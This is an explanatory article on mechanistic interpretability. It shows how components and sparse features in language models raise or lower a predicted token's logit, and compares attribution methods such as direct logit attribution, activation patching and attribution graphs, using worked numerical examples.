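# Features that suppress and features that promote a predicted token in language-model circuits

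## What are logits, features and circuits?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Thousands of components inside the model contribute to that result, often in opposite directions. For any target token, meaning the token whose prediction a researcher wants to explain, some components promote it by raising its score and others suppress it by lowering its score. Several groups studying GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, found components that worked against the correct answer on narrow tests. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to explain what one such component does across ordinary text. They do not claim to know why models form these components.

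Research on features that suppress or promote a token belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking down its internal computation. Much of the confusion about suppression comes from conflating four different effects: a lower score for a token, a lower probability for it, a worse prediction overall, and a less confident model. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how the model computes the score.

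### One prediction, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). If the text so far is "All's fair in love and", the model splits it into tokens and looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and the largest version of the model uses 1,600 numbers for each.

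From then on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Layer after layer modifies these vectors, and always in the same way, by adding another vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. At the last position of the example, where the model has to predict what follows "and", the sum is:

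final vector = embedding of "and" + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what one component adds stays there until another component adds its negative. A transformer therefore needs no separate mechanism for removing information. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which hints that some components remove information this way to free up space in the stream.

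Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each position separately and consist of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that activation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) treat the input weights as a pattern detector and the output vector as what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.

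The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and holds one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final vector by a token's column, number by number, and adds up the products (a dot product) to get that token's logit, or raw score. The more the final vector points along the column for "love", the higher the logit of "love".

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit of "love" splits into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the embedding. Any of these terms can be negative, and nearly everything researchers have established about suppression builds on this fact. Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the final vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if one holds that scale fixed, as researchers normally do.

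### From logits to probabilities

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The model converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model has a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as logits having no absolute scale, so a logit of 2 can't be interpreted without the other logits. The probabilities must also add up to one, so if A's probability falls, the total probability of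 B and C rises by the same amount.

Training pushes the model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of this is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the toy example, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4, if B comes next and about 0.4 if A does.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of all the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.67, about 67 in 100 should be the actual next token. If only 50 in 100 are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many predictions, so we can't measure it from a single prompt.

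### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head uses one matrix of learned weights, the QK ("query-key") matrix, to determine which earlier positions it draws on, and another, the OV ("output-value") matrix, to determine what it adds from them to the residual stream. For each earlier position, the head combines the vector there, the vector at the current position and the QK matrix into a single number. A softmax over positions turns these numbers into attention weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the vector at each earlier position by the OV matrix, scales each result by its attention weight, and adds the scaled results to the residual stream at the current position.

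Elhage and colleagues justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment. The model runs once while every head's attention weights are recorded, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the models they studied, which had attention heads but no MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This makes the OV half far easier to analyse.

The split between the QK and OV halves also causes visible errors. In a one-layer model, a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in". The QK half attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and the OV half then raises the same words in both cases. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in real weights.

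They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models seemed to copy, meaning that they raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. They based this count on a summary statistic of the OV weights, which they called strong evidence rather than proof. Copying is useful because text repeats itself, but a repeated word is often the wrong guess, so components that lower those logits can also be useful.

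### Why single neurons mislead, and what researchers use in their place

Labeling a model's neurons and attention heads one by one mostly fails to explain the model. Single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they become active on several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the same is true of attention heads. Ferrando and colleagues give two likely reasons. A model may spread one concept across many neurons, and it may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In small models trained on artificial data, superposition appears when each concept is rare, as most concepts in real text are.

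A neuron that activates in unrelated contexts is hard to label usefully as promoting or suppressing a token. Suppose a neuron lowers the logit of "love" and is active on proverbs, legal boilerplate and French verbs. The label "suppresses *love*" is true, but it explains hardly anything about why the model lowers "love" in a proverb.

The common remedy is to train a second, much simpler network on the first one's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector from inside the model and learns to rebuild it as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are features. Each has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is what the feature adds. Leaving out some constant terms:

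activation of a feature = max(0, encoder vector · input vector)

rebuilt vector = sum over all features of (activation × decoder vector)

Training minimises the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the target, plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so only a few features account for any one vector. These features often match something a person can recognise. Activations in this formula are never negative, so whether an active feature raises or lowers a token's logit depends on the direction of its decoder vector.

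A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that this matters for tracing influence. To follow an autoencoder feature through an ordinary MLP layer, a researcher has to pass through an enormous number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and whatever comes out holds for that one input. With a transcoder, the connection between two features has a part that depends only on learned weights and so holds for every input. In GPT-2 Small they could read off from weights alone that the token fragments exciting one feature most were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It is a feature for European surnames, mostly Polish ones. (Excite and inhibit are the words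 for raising and lowering the activity of a feature; promote and suppress are for tokens.)

Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. This supports only the claim that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable, because the sample was small and the researchers did the rating themselves.

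Faithfulness to the original model is the harder test. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts by choosing ones that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure is probably lower than the average over all text would be. Even so, a feature is part of an approximation to the model, so any claim about what it does still needs to be checked against the model itself.

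### Circuits, and two ways of looking inside

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that together produce most of a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are the parts (heads, neurons, features) and whose edges represent the influence of one part on another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" excite features for producing a D in the right place. These features and their counterparts for "Analytics" and "Group" excite a feature for the whole string "DAG", which promotes the token. Their attribution graphs each cover a single prompt and assign a signed number to every edge.

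A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, and ablation is the basic way to test it. The researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures how the prediction changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, in which case the change in its prediction reflects that state as much as the missing component. Later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides part of its effect.

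The logit lens gives a view of a prediction in progress. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and the trick is very simple: take the residual stream after some middle layer and apply the final unembedding to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. On the largest GPT-2, sensible candidates often appeared around the middle of the network and the later layers refined them. After "model with 175", for example, the intermediate top candidate was "million", before the model settled on a comma. (The text really continued with "billion".)

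Researchers use the lens to find out what a model was predicting before a suppressing component acted, so the lens's limits are especially relevant to suppression. *interpreting GPT* itself warns that the lens shows only part of what the activations hold. Ferrando and colleagues note that the intermediate readings are implausible on some models. Other researchers have responded by training a small correction for each layer, a method known as the tuned lens.

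### Love and war

McDougall and colleagues use the prompt "All's fair in love and" to illustrate opposed influences on one token. Components in earlier layers of GPT-2 Small promote "love", because the word has just appeared and copying a recent word is often correct. The logit lens shows "love" as a strong candidate at that stage. Then an attention head in a late layer attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit.

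The head can make "war" more likely by lowering the logit of "love". Suppose, using the invented logits from the toy example, that "love" has a logit of 2, "war" has a logit of 1, and a single other token with a logit of 0 stands for the rest of the vocabulary. "Love" then has a probability of 0.67 and "war" has 0.24. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the probability of "love" falls to 0.21 and that of "war" rises to 0.58. The loss on "war", the correct token, drops from about 1.4 to about 0.55, although the head hasn't changed the logit of "war".

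## When does a feature count as suppressing a token?

Whether a feature suppresses a token depends on the measure. Researchers use at least four: the token's logit, its probability, the difference between its logit and another token's, and the loss on the actual next token. A feature can raise some of these and lower others on the same prompt, so a claim like "this feature suppresses *love*" is incomplete without the measure.

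In the toy vocabulary from before, the tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose one active feature contributed +0.5 to A's logit, +1.5 to B's and nothing to C's. Without that feature, the logits would be 1.5, −0.5 and 0, assuming nothing else in the model reacts to its absence.

| Measure | Without the feature | With the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
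| Probability of A | 0.736 | 0.665 | −0.071 |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Loss if A comes next | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.10 |
| Loss if B comes next | 2.31 | 1.41 | −0.90 |

All six rows describe the same effect of one feature. The feature raised A's logit but made A less likely, because it raised B's logit by more. It promotes A relative to C but suppresses A relative to B. It makes the prediction worse if the next token is A and much better if it is B.

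### A sign needs a reference point

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any token's probability. A component that raised all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits by 10 would therefore have no direct effect on the output, but measured by raw logits, it would look like a strong promoter of every token.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) puts GPT-2's raw logit for a target token at around −100. A method that divides this logit among the model's components mostly explains an offset that the softmax cancels. To remove the offset, the paper subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which is called mean-centring. In the toy example, the feature's mean contribution is (0.5 + 1.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67, so its centred effect on A is 0.5 − 0.67, or about −0.17, which has the same sign as the change in A's probability.

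The sign of a feature's mean-centred effect on a token's logit doesn't always match the direction in which the feature changes that token's probability, because the mean gives every token equal weight and nearly all tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the target's logit, 3 to the logit of the only other likely token, and nothing to the remaining 50,255. The mean contribution is close to zero, so the centred effect on the target is about +1, but the target loses probability if the two tokens started out about equally likely.

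One remedy is to average over fewer tokens. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) studies multiple-choice questions with four options, and compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the mean change across the four. This measure also reflects any drop a component causes in the wrong options' logits, which the correct answer's logit alone would miss. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which also uses multiple-choice questions, gives a reason to look at logits as well as probabilities. A component that demotes an option gives it a lower-than-average logit, but after the softmax that option and an average one can both have probabilities near zero.

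The logit difference compares a token's logit with that of a single rival. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when they disagree. They argue that components work by addition. If a component always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that has already appeared twice, it always adds 1 to the difference in favour of the other name, whatever the other components do. The component's effect on probability depends on the starting probability, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

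The logit difference has weaknesses too. It doesn't show which of the two logits moved. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that damages the model can look like an improvement, because a damaged model tends to spread its probability more evenly, making whichever wrong answer it had favoured less likely. They advise checking the two logits separately. The logit difference also depends on the choice of rival, which in the toy example decides whether the feature's effect on A is +0.5 or −1.0.

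### What decides whether the probability falls

Probability needs no chosen rival, since the softmax already compares the target with every other token. Some calculus shows how. Write z(i) for the logit of token i and p(i) for its probability. The log-probability of the target token t is:

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp z(i)

Suppose a feature adds a small amount c(i) to each logit. The first term rises by c(t). In the second term, raising one logit z(i) a little raises the logarithm of the sum by that amount multiplied by exp z(i) / Σ exp z, which is just p(i). Adding up these effects over all tokens gives:

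change in log p(t) ≈ c(t) − Σ p(i) c(i)

The change equals the feature's contribution to the target token minus its average contribution across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the same constant to every c(i) does not affect this difference, because the probabilities sum to one. So a feature suppresses a token, in the sense of making it less probable, if it contributes less to that token than this weighted average.

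In the toy example, the weighted average is 0.70 when the probabilities come from the run with the feature, so the formula predicts a change of −0.20 in A's log-probability. With probabilities from the run without the feature, the average is 0.52 and the predicted change is −0.02. The true change is −0.10. The predictions differ because a contribution of 1.5 is large enough to shift the probabilities as the feature acts. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives a formula of the same form that is exact for changes of any size. It weights each token by the logarithmic mean of its probabilities before and after (the change in probability divided by the change in log-probability), rescaled so that the weights sum to one. In the toy example, the weights are about 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13 and the average contribution is 0.60, so the formula gives the true change, 0.5 − 0.60 = −0.10.

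The formula also implies that the sign can flip between prompts even when the feature adds the same amount to each logit. Suppose that on another prompt B's logit is 5 lower, both with and without the feature, and everything else is the same. B is now so unlikely that adding 1.5 to its logit has little effect, and the feature raises A's probability from 0.82 to 0.88.

If a component changes only the target's logit, the formula reduces to (1 − p(t)) × c(t), so the target's logit and probability move in the same direction. But a feature nearly always changes other logits too, because its decoder vector has a nonzero dot product with almost every column of the unembedding matrix. The target's logit and probability can then move in opposite directions.

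The factor (1 − p(t)) also explains why log-probability barely responds once the model is nearly certain of the target. Plain probability can also miss suppression because it can't go below zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this problem in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that noticeably hurt the model on this task. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", ran the model on the altered sentence, and then restored one head's output at a time from the original run to see how the prediction for "Mary" changed.

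On the altered sentences, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which put the threshold for a negative effect at −0.027. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, but the logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

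### Suppressing a token and harming the model

Those two heads made the model's predictions worse because they lowered the correct token's logit. Lowering only a wrong token's logit reduces the loss, as in the "love" and "war" example.

Over many prompts, the same feature will sometimes suppress the right token and sometimes a wrong one. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) distinguishes how much each connection inside a model changes the output from whether it improves the predictions. The paper uses virtual weights, the direct connections found by multiplying out the matrices between two parts of the model. The virtual weight between a feature and a token is the dot product of the feature's decoder vector and the token's unembedding column.

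They call the size of a weight's effect its effectiveness, and estimate it as:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Var(a)

Here a is the list of contributions the weight makes to the logits, and Var is the variance of those contributions under the model's own probabilities. The formula approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's outputs with and without the weight. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the formula correctly gives it zero effectiveness because a constant has no variance. For the toy feature as a whole, the formula gives 0.11 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), while the actual divergence is 0.10. Effectiveness has no sign, so a promoting weight and a suppressing weight can score equally.

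Helpfulness does have a sign. It is the average change in the loss when one removes the weight, and it is positive if the loss rises. For a weight that contributes c to the logit of a single token, whose probability is p with the weight in place, Turner and colleagues derive the change exactly:

- if the token does not come next: log(1 − p(1 − e^(−c)))
- if the token does come next: the same expression plus c

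A suppressing weight with c = −1 and p = 0.10 lowers the token's probability from 0.23 to 0.10. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.16 when another token comes next and lowers it by 0.84 when the suppressed token does. The weight therefore reduces the loss on average if the suppressed token comes next less than about 16 per cent of the time. A suppressing weight can thus improve a model by correcting a token to which the rest of the model assigns too much probability, even though it raises the loss every time that token comes next.

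Estimating a real weight's average helpfulness takes a lot of text, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, and expanded the result into about 331 million virtual weights. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. Of these weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent did nothing.

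### Signs that serve no function

Many virtual weights are a side effect of superposition, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When a model has more features than dimensions, the features can't all be at right angles to one another, or to the tokens' unembedding columns. A feature for French word endings will then have nonzero products, some positive and some negative, with tokens unrelated to French. These connections change the logits, but the model gains nothing from them.

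Olah and colleagues consider more than one definition of these interference weights. One compares the model's weights with the ideal weights it would have if it didn't need to compress anything. Another is based on whether the loss improves when each weight is removed. They describe the note as very preliminary and have low confidence in its claims. They find that real weights and interference weights can overlap in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't reliably remove the interference. Of their findings, this is the biggest problem for anyone reading signs off weights.

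Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and found a clear case in their trained model. When the input ends in "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths through the model give "utions" a logit so low that the weight rarely matters. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

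The "utions" weight is positive, but the same reasoning applies to negative weights. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its strongest negative weights on tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights are intuitive for such a feature, as Turner and colleagues say, but if " European" was already extremely unlikely in the middle of Chinese text, lowering its logit further would change almost nothing. A large negative weight on a token that was already very unlikely is therefore weak evidence that the feature's function is to suppress it.

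Effectiveness was a better guide than raw size in most of the tests. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But ranking by effectiveness did not reliably beat ranking by size for the negative weights from features to tokens, which are the weights that suppress. The formula suggests a possible reason. For a weight that affects one token, effectiveness on a single prompt is ½c²p(1 − p), where p is the probability after the weight has acted, so the formula underestimates the effect of a weight that has pushed p close to zero. For example, if a token would have a probability of 0.5 and a weight lowers its logit by 5, the probability falls to 0.007. The formula then gives an effectiveness of 0.08 nats, although the true divergence is at least 0.65.

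Even by this measure, negative weights make up a sizeable part of what the model does. Their effectiveness sums to 1.59, about 30 per cent of the total, while that of positive weights sums to 3.62. Both sums include weights that lead to features and attention scores as well as weights that lead to tokens.

### A fixed sign, or a sign on one prompt

A virtual weight is the same on every prompt, so its sign can permanently label a feature as promoting or suppressing a token if the feature's activation is never negative. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to models that read both images and text, computes the influence of one node on another as the source's activation multiplied by a weight. Most sparse autoencoder and transcoder features have no negative activations, so the sign of the weight determines the sign of their direct contribution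 to a token's logit.

Only the feature's direct contribution to the logit has this fixed sign. Its effect on the token's probability can still change sign, as it did when B was no longer a likely alternative. Its indirect effect through later layers can also have either sign.

In many current language models, an ordinary neuron can promote a token on one prompt and weakly suppress it on another, with no change in its weights, because its activation can be positive or negative. These models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.17. Suppose the product of a neuron's output vector with the unembedding column for "love" is +2. When the neuron's input is 3, its activation is about 3 and it adds about 6 to the logit of "love". When its input is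 −0.75, its activation is about −0.17 and it subtracts about 0.34.

In a gated MLP layer, the same neuron can suppress a token as strongly as it promotes it. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes the first (the gate input) through a smooth activation function and multiplies the result by the second. The second sum can have either sign, so the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, suppose a neuron has an output product of +2 for "love", a gate input of 3 and the SiLU activation function. It adds about 5.7 to the logit of "love" if the second sum is +1 and subtracts about 5.7 if it is −1. Its output weights alone therefore don't determine whether it promotes or suppresses the token.

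*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2026) shows that models use the small negative values of GELU and SiLU. The researchers picked a small set of neurons whose outputs have an unusual distribution and which respond differently to similar inputs. Whenever the input to one of these neurons' activation functions was negative, they set it to zero. The models' predictions became substantially worse, and their scores on two grammar tests dropped sharply. Doing the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons left grammar largely intact. The experiment didn't measure the sign of each neuron's effect on particular tokens, or how often a neuron switches between promoting and suppressing the same token.

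### Subtracting a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model designed to have readable features. It routes its predictions through a layer of concepts just before the unembedding. It fills in masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one, but it computes logits in the same way as next-token models. Some concepts have human-readable labels from a library of over 33,000, and the model learns others without labels. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector. The logit of any token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and a leftover term.

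Activations are never negative, so each concept's direct effect on each token has a fixed sign, which is the sign of the dot product of the concept's vector and the token's unembedding vector. Madsen and colleagues call a token anti-aligned with a concept if that product is negative. An active concept lowers the logits of its anti-aligned tokens, whether or not they are related to the concept's meaning.

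The obvious way to suppress a concept is to subtract its alignment with each token, multiplied by some strength, from that token's logit. This lowers the logits of tokens that express the concept, but raises those of tokens with negative alignment. When Madsen and colleagues did this to a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the method promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They warn that such tokens can dominate the generated text.

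Their solution is a ReLU gate, which replaces negative alignments with zero before the subtraction:

new logit = old logit − strength × max(0, alignment)

In an invented example, "journal", "problem" and "the" have logits of 2, 1 and 1, and alignments with the publishing concept of +2, −1 and 0. "Problem" starts with a probability of 0.21. Plain subtraction at strength 1 changes the logits to 0, 2 and 1, which raises the probability of "problem" to 0.67. With the gate, the logits become 0, 1 and 1. "Problem" still rises, to 0.42, because the probability that "journal" loses is split between the other two tokens, but "the" rises by the same amount. The gate therefore stops an anti-aligned token from gaining on unaligned ones, though its probability can still rise.

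Besides using the gate, Madsen and colleagues push the model's internal vectors away from the concept in a range of layers. The gate doesn't apply to this push, which can still raise the logits of anti-aligned tokens.

The gate also uses an alignment of zero as the boundary between tokens that express the concept and tokens that don't, but the model's predictions don't determine where zero is. Adding 1 to all three alignments in the example makes them 3, 0 and 1. The concept then adds an extra constant to every logit whenever it is active, which changes no probability. But no alignment is negative any more, so the gate does nothing, and turning the concept down sends "problem" to 0.67 again. Subtracting the average alignment over the vocabulary before applying the gate would make the result independent of such shifts, but thousands of irrelevant tokens would then affect where zero lies.

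## How is the sign of a node's influence calculated?

Researchers can calculate the sign and size of a component's effect on a token in several ways. These methods differ in how much computation they require, what they compare the component with, and whether they count its effects through later components. Two correct calculations can therefore give the same component opposite signs.

### Direct logit attribution

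The cheapest method, direct logit attribution, calculates one component's term in the sum that makes up a token's logit:

direct contribution to token t = (component's output vector / normalisation scale) · unembedding column of t

A component adds to the token's logit if the result is positive and subtracts from it if the result is negative. One forward pass (a single run of the model on the prompt) gives the output vectors of all components, and each contribution then takes one dot product to calculate.

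In an example from the online tutorial *Attribution*, an attention head contributes +1.84 to the logit of "Paris". A raw logit value alone doesn't show whether the head makes "Paris" more probable.

Researchers can apply the same calculation to a feature's decoder vector, without any prompt, to list the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. For a feature that Ameisen and colleagues labelled "say DA_", the top of the list includes "ada", "da" and "dag", which fit the label. The bottom includes "kr", "atius" and "Burke", which have no obvious connection to it. The negative signs for these tokens are arithmetically correct, but they could easily be interference.

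Direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later layers. An attention head in an early layer may contribute nothing directly to the logit for "Paris" and still determine the answer, because a later MLP layer responds to the head's output.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation captures those later effects, because the rest of the model runs again with the component's output replaced. Activation patching is the version in which the replacement comes from another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching a component n as:

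effect = metric(run with n replaced) − metric(normal run)

If the metric is the target token's logit, removing a promoting component's output lowers the logit, so the component gets a negative score. A suppressing component gets a positive score because the logit rises when its output is removed.

The sign also depends on what replaces the node's output. Suppose a head subtracts 1 from the logit of "Mary" on the original prompt and 3 on a second prompt, and affects nothing else. If a researcher replaces its output with zeros, the logit rises by 1, so the head suppresses "Mary" compared with having no output. If the researcher instead patches in its output from the second prompt, the logit falls by 2, so the head promotes "Mary" compared with its effect on that prompt.

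Ablation and patching normally measure a total effect, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes as the effect through all possible pathways. To measure only the direct effect, a researcher can hold the later components at their original outputs during the second run. circuit-tracer, an open-source library for building and testing graphs of features, offers this as an option.

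This method takes a lot of computation because every component needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each position in the text as a separate component, which gives Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each activation changes. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, produces the gradient for every component in one go. The estimate is:

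estimated effect = (replacement activation − normal activation) · gradient of the metric

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. The sign means the same thing as in activation patching if the researcher subtracts in the same order.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the normal activation to the replacement. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes the method miss important components. In one, an attention weight is close to its maximum. A small change in the head's input then barely moves the weight, so the gradient is nearly zero, although a large change could move the head's attention to another word. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

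The other situation, in which effects cancel, matters more for suppression. A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, and if they nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, re-estimates the total effect each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. It finds components that plain attribution patching missed, but requires one backward pass per layer. Because GradDrop averages absolute values, its scores don't show whether a component promotes or suppresses the token.

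Integrated gradients deal with the constant-rate assumption differently. Instead of taking the gradient at one end, the researcher takes it at several points on the straight line between the two activations and averages:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − normal activation) · average gradient along the line

For example, suppose the metric depends on one activation x as max(0, x − 1), and x is 3 in the normal run and 0 in the replacement. The true effect of patching is −2. The gradient is 1 at x = 3, which gives an estimate of −3, and 0 at x = 0, which gives an estimate of 0. The average gradient along the line between the two points is 2/3, which gives an estimate of exactly −2.

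Each point on the line needs its own forward and backward pass. To save passes, a researcher can move all the features in a layer along the line together, but each feature's number is then a share of the layer's joint effect and no longer equals the effect of patching that feature alone. Hanna and colleagues consider gradient methods faster than ablation but lower in quality, so it is worth confirming an important sign with an actual ablation.

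### Contrastive attribution

All of these methods work with a logit difference as well as with a single logit. For direct logit attribution, this means subtracting one unembedding column from another before taking the dot product:

contribution to t over rival r = output vector · (column of t − column of r)

A positive result means that the component favours t over r. The calculation takes no more computation than it does for a single token, and the circuit-tracer library accepts such differences as targets.

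Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" with 65 per cent confidence. They found one path from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including both "basketball" and "football", and another from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features. The basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

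Contrastive attribution on "basketball" minus "football" would shrink the general sports path's influence, because whatever the path adds equally to both logits cancels. The basketball features would stand out, because their effects on the two logits push the difference in the same direction. This helps explain why the model chose one sport over another, but not why it named a sport at all.

Like any logit difference, a contrastive score doesn't show how each of the two logits changed. A feature that adds 0.6 to the "basketball" logit and subtracts 0.2 from the "football" logit scores +0.8. A feature that adds 0.9 to "basketball" and 0.1 to "football" gets the same score, but only the first feature suppresses "football".

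### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph gives a signed direct effect for every connected pair of nodes. The original model's nonlinear parts would complicate calculating these effects, so Ameisen and colleagues first build a simplified version of the model for the prompt they want to explain.

The method first replaces the output of each MLP layer with the sum of its transcoder features. The features never reproduce the output perfectly, so the method adds the difference back as an error node, which is a fixed, unexplained vector. The simplified model's output then exactly matches the original's, but only on the prompt being analyzed.

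Next they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The steps between one feature and the next are then linear, because the model only adds vectors together or multiplies them by fixed matrices. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active.

The edge from a source feature s to a target node t is then:

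edge from s to t = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

*Circuit Insights* (2025), following Dunefsky and colleagues, describes the simplest case, in which the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues also include routes through attention heads, where each head multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and its frozen attention weight. The full virtual weight is the sum over all routes that don't pass through another feature. The sign of the dot product is the same for every prompt, but the sign of the full weight can change because attention weights vary between prompts.

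"Direct" therefore has a broader meaning here than in direct logit attribution. Attention heads aren't nodes in this graph, so the edges include their effects. Suppose a feature for the word "love" has an activation of 4. A copying head attends to "love" with a weight of 0.5, and its OV matrix turns each unit of the feature into +0.6 on the logit of "love". A suppressing head attends with a weight of 0.8 and turns each unit into −0.5. Their contributions are 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = +1.2 and 4 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.6, which the graph combines into a single edge of −0.4. The graph correctly records a net suppression, but it doesn't show that the two heads had opposite effects or why either attended to "love".

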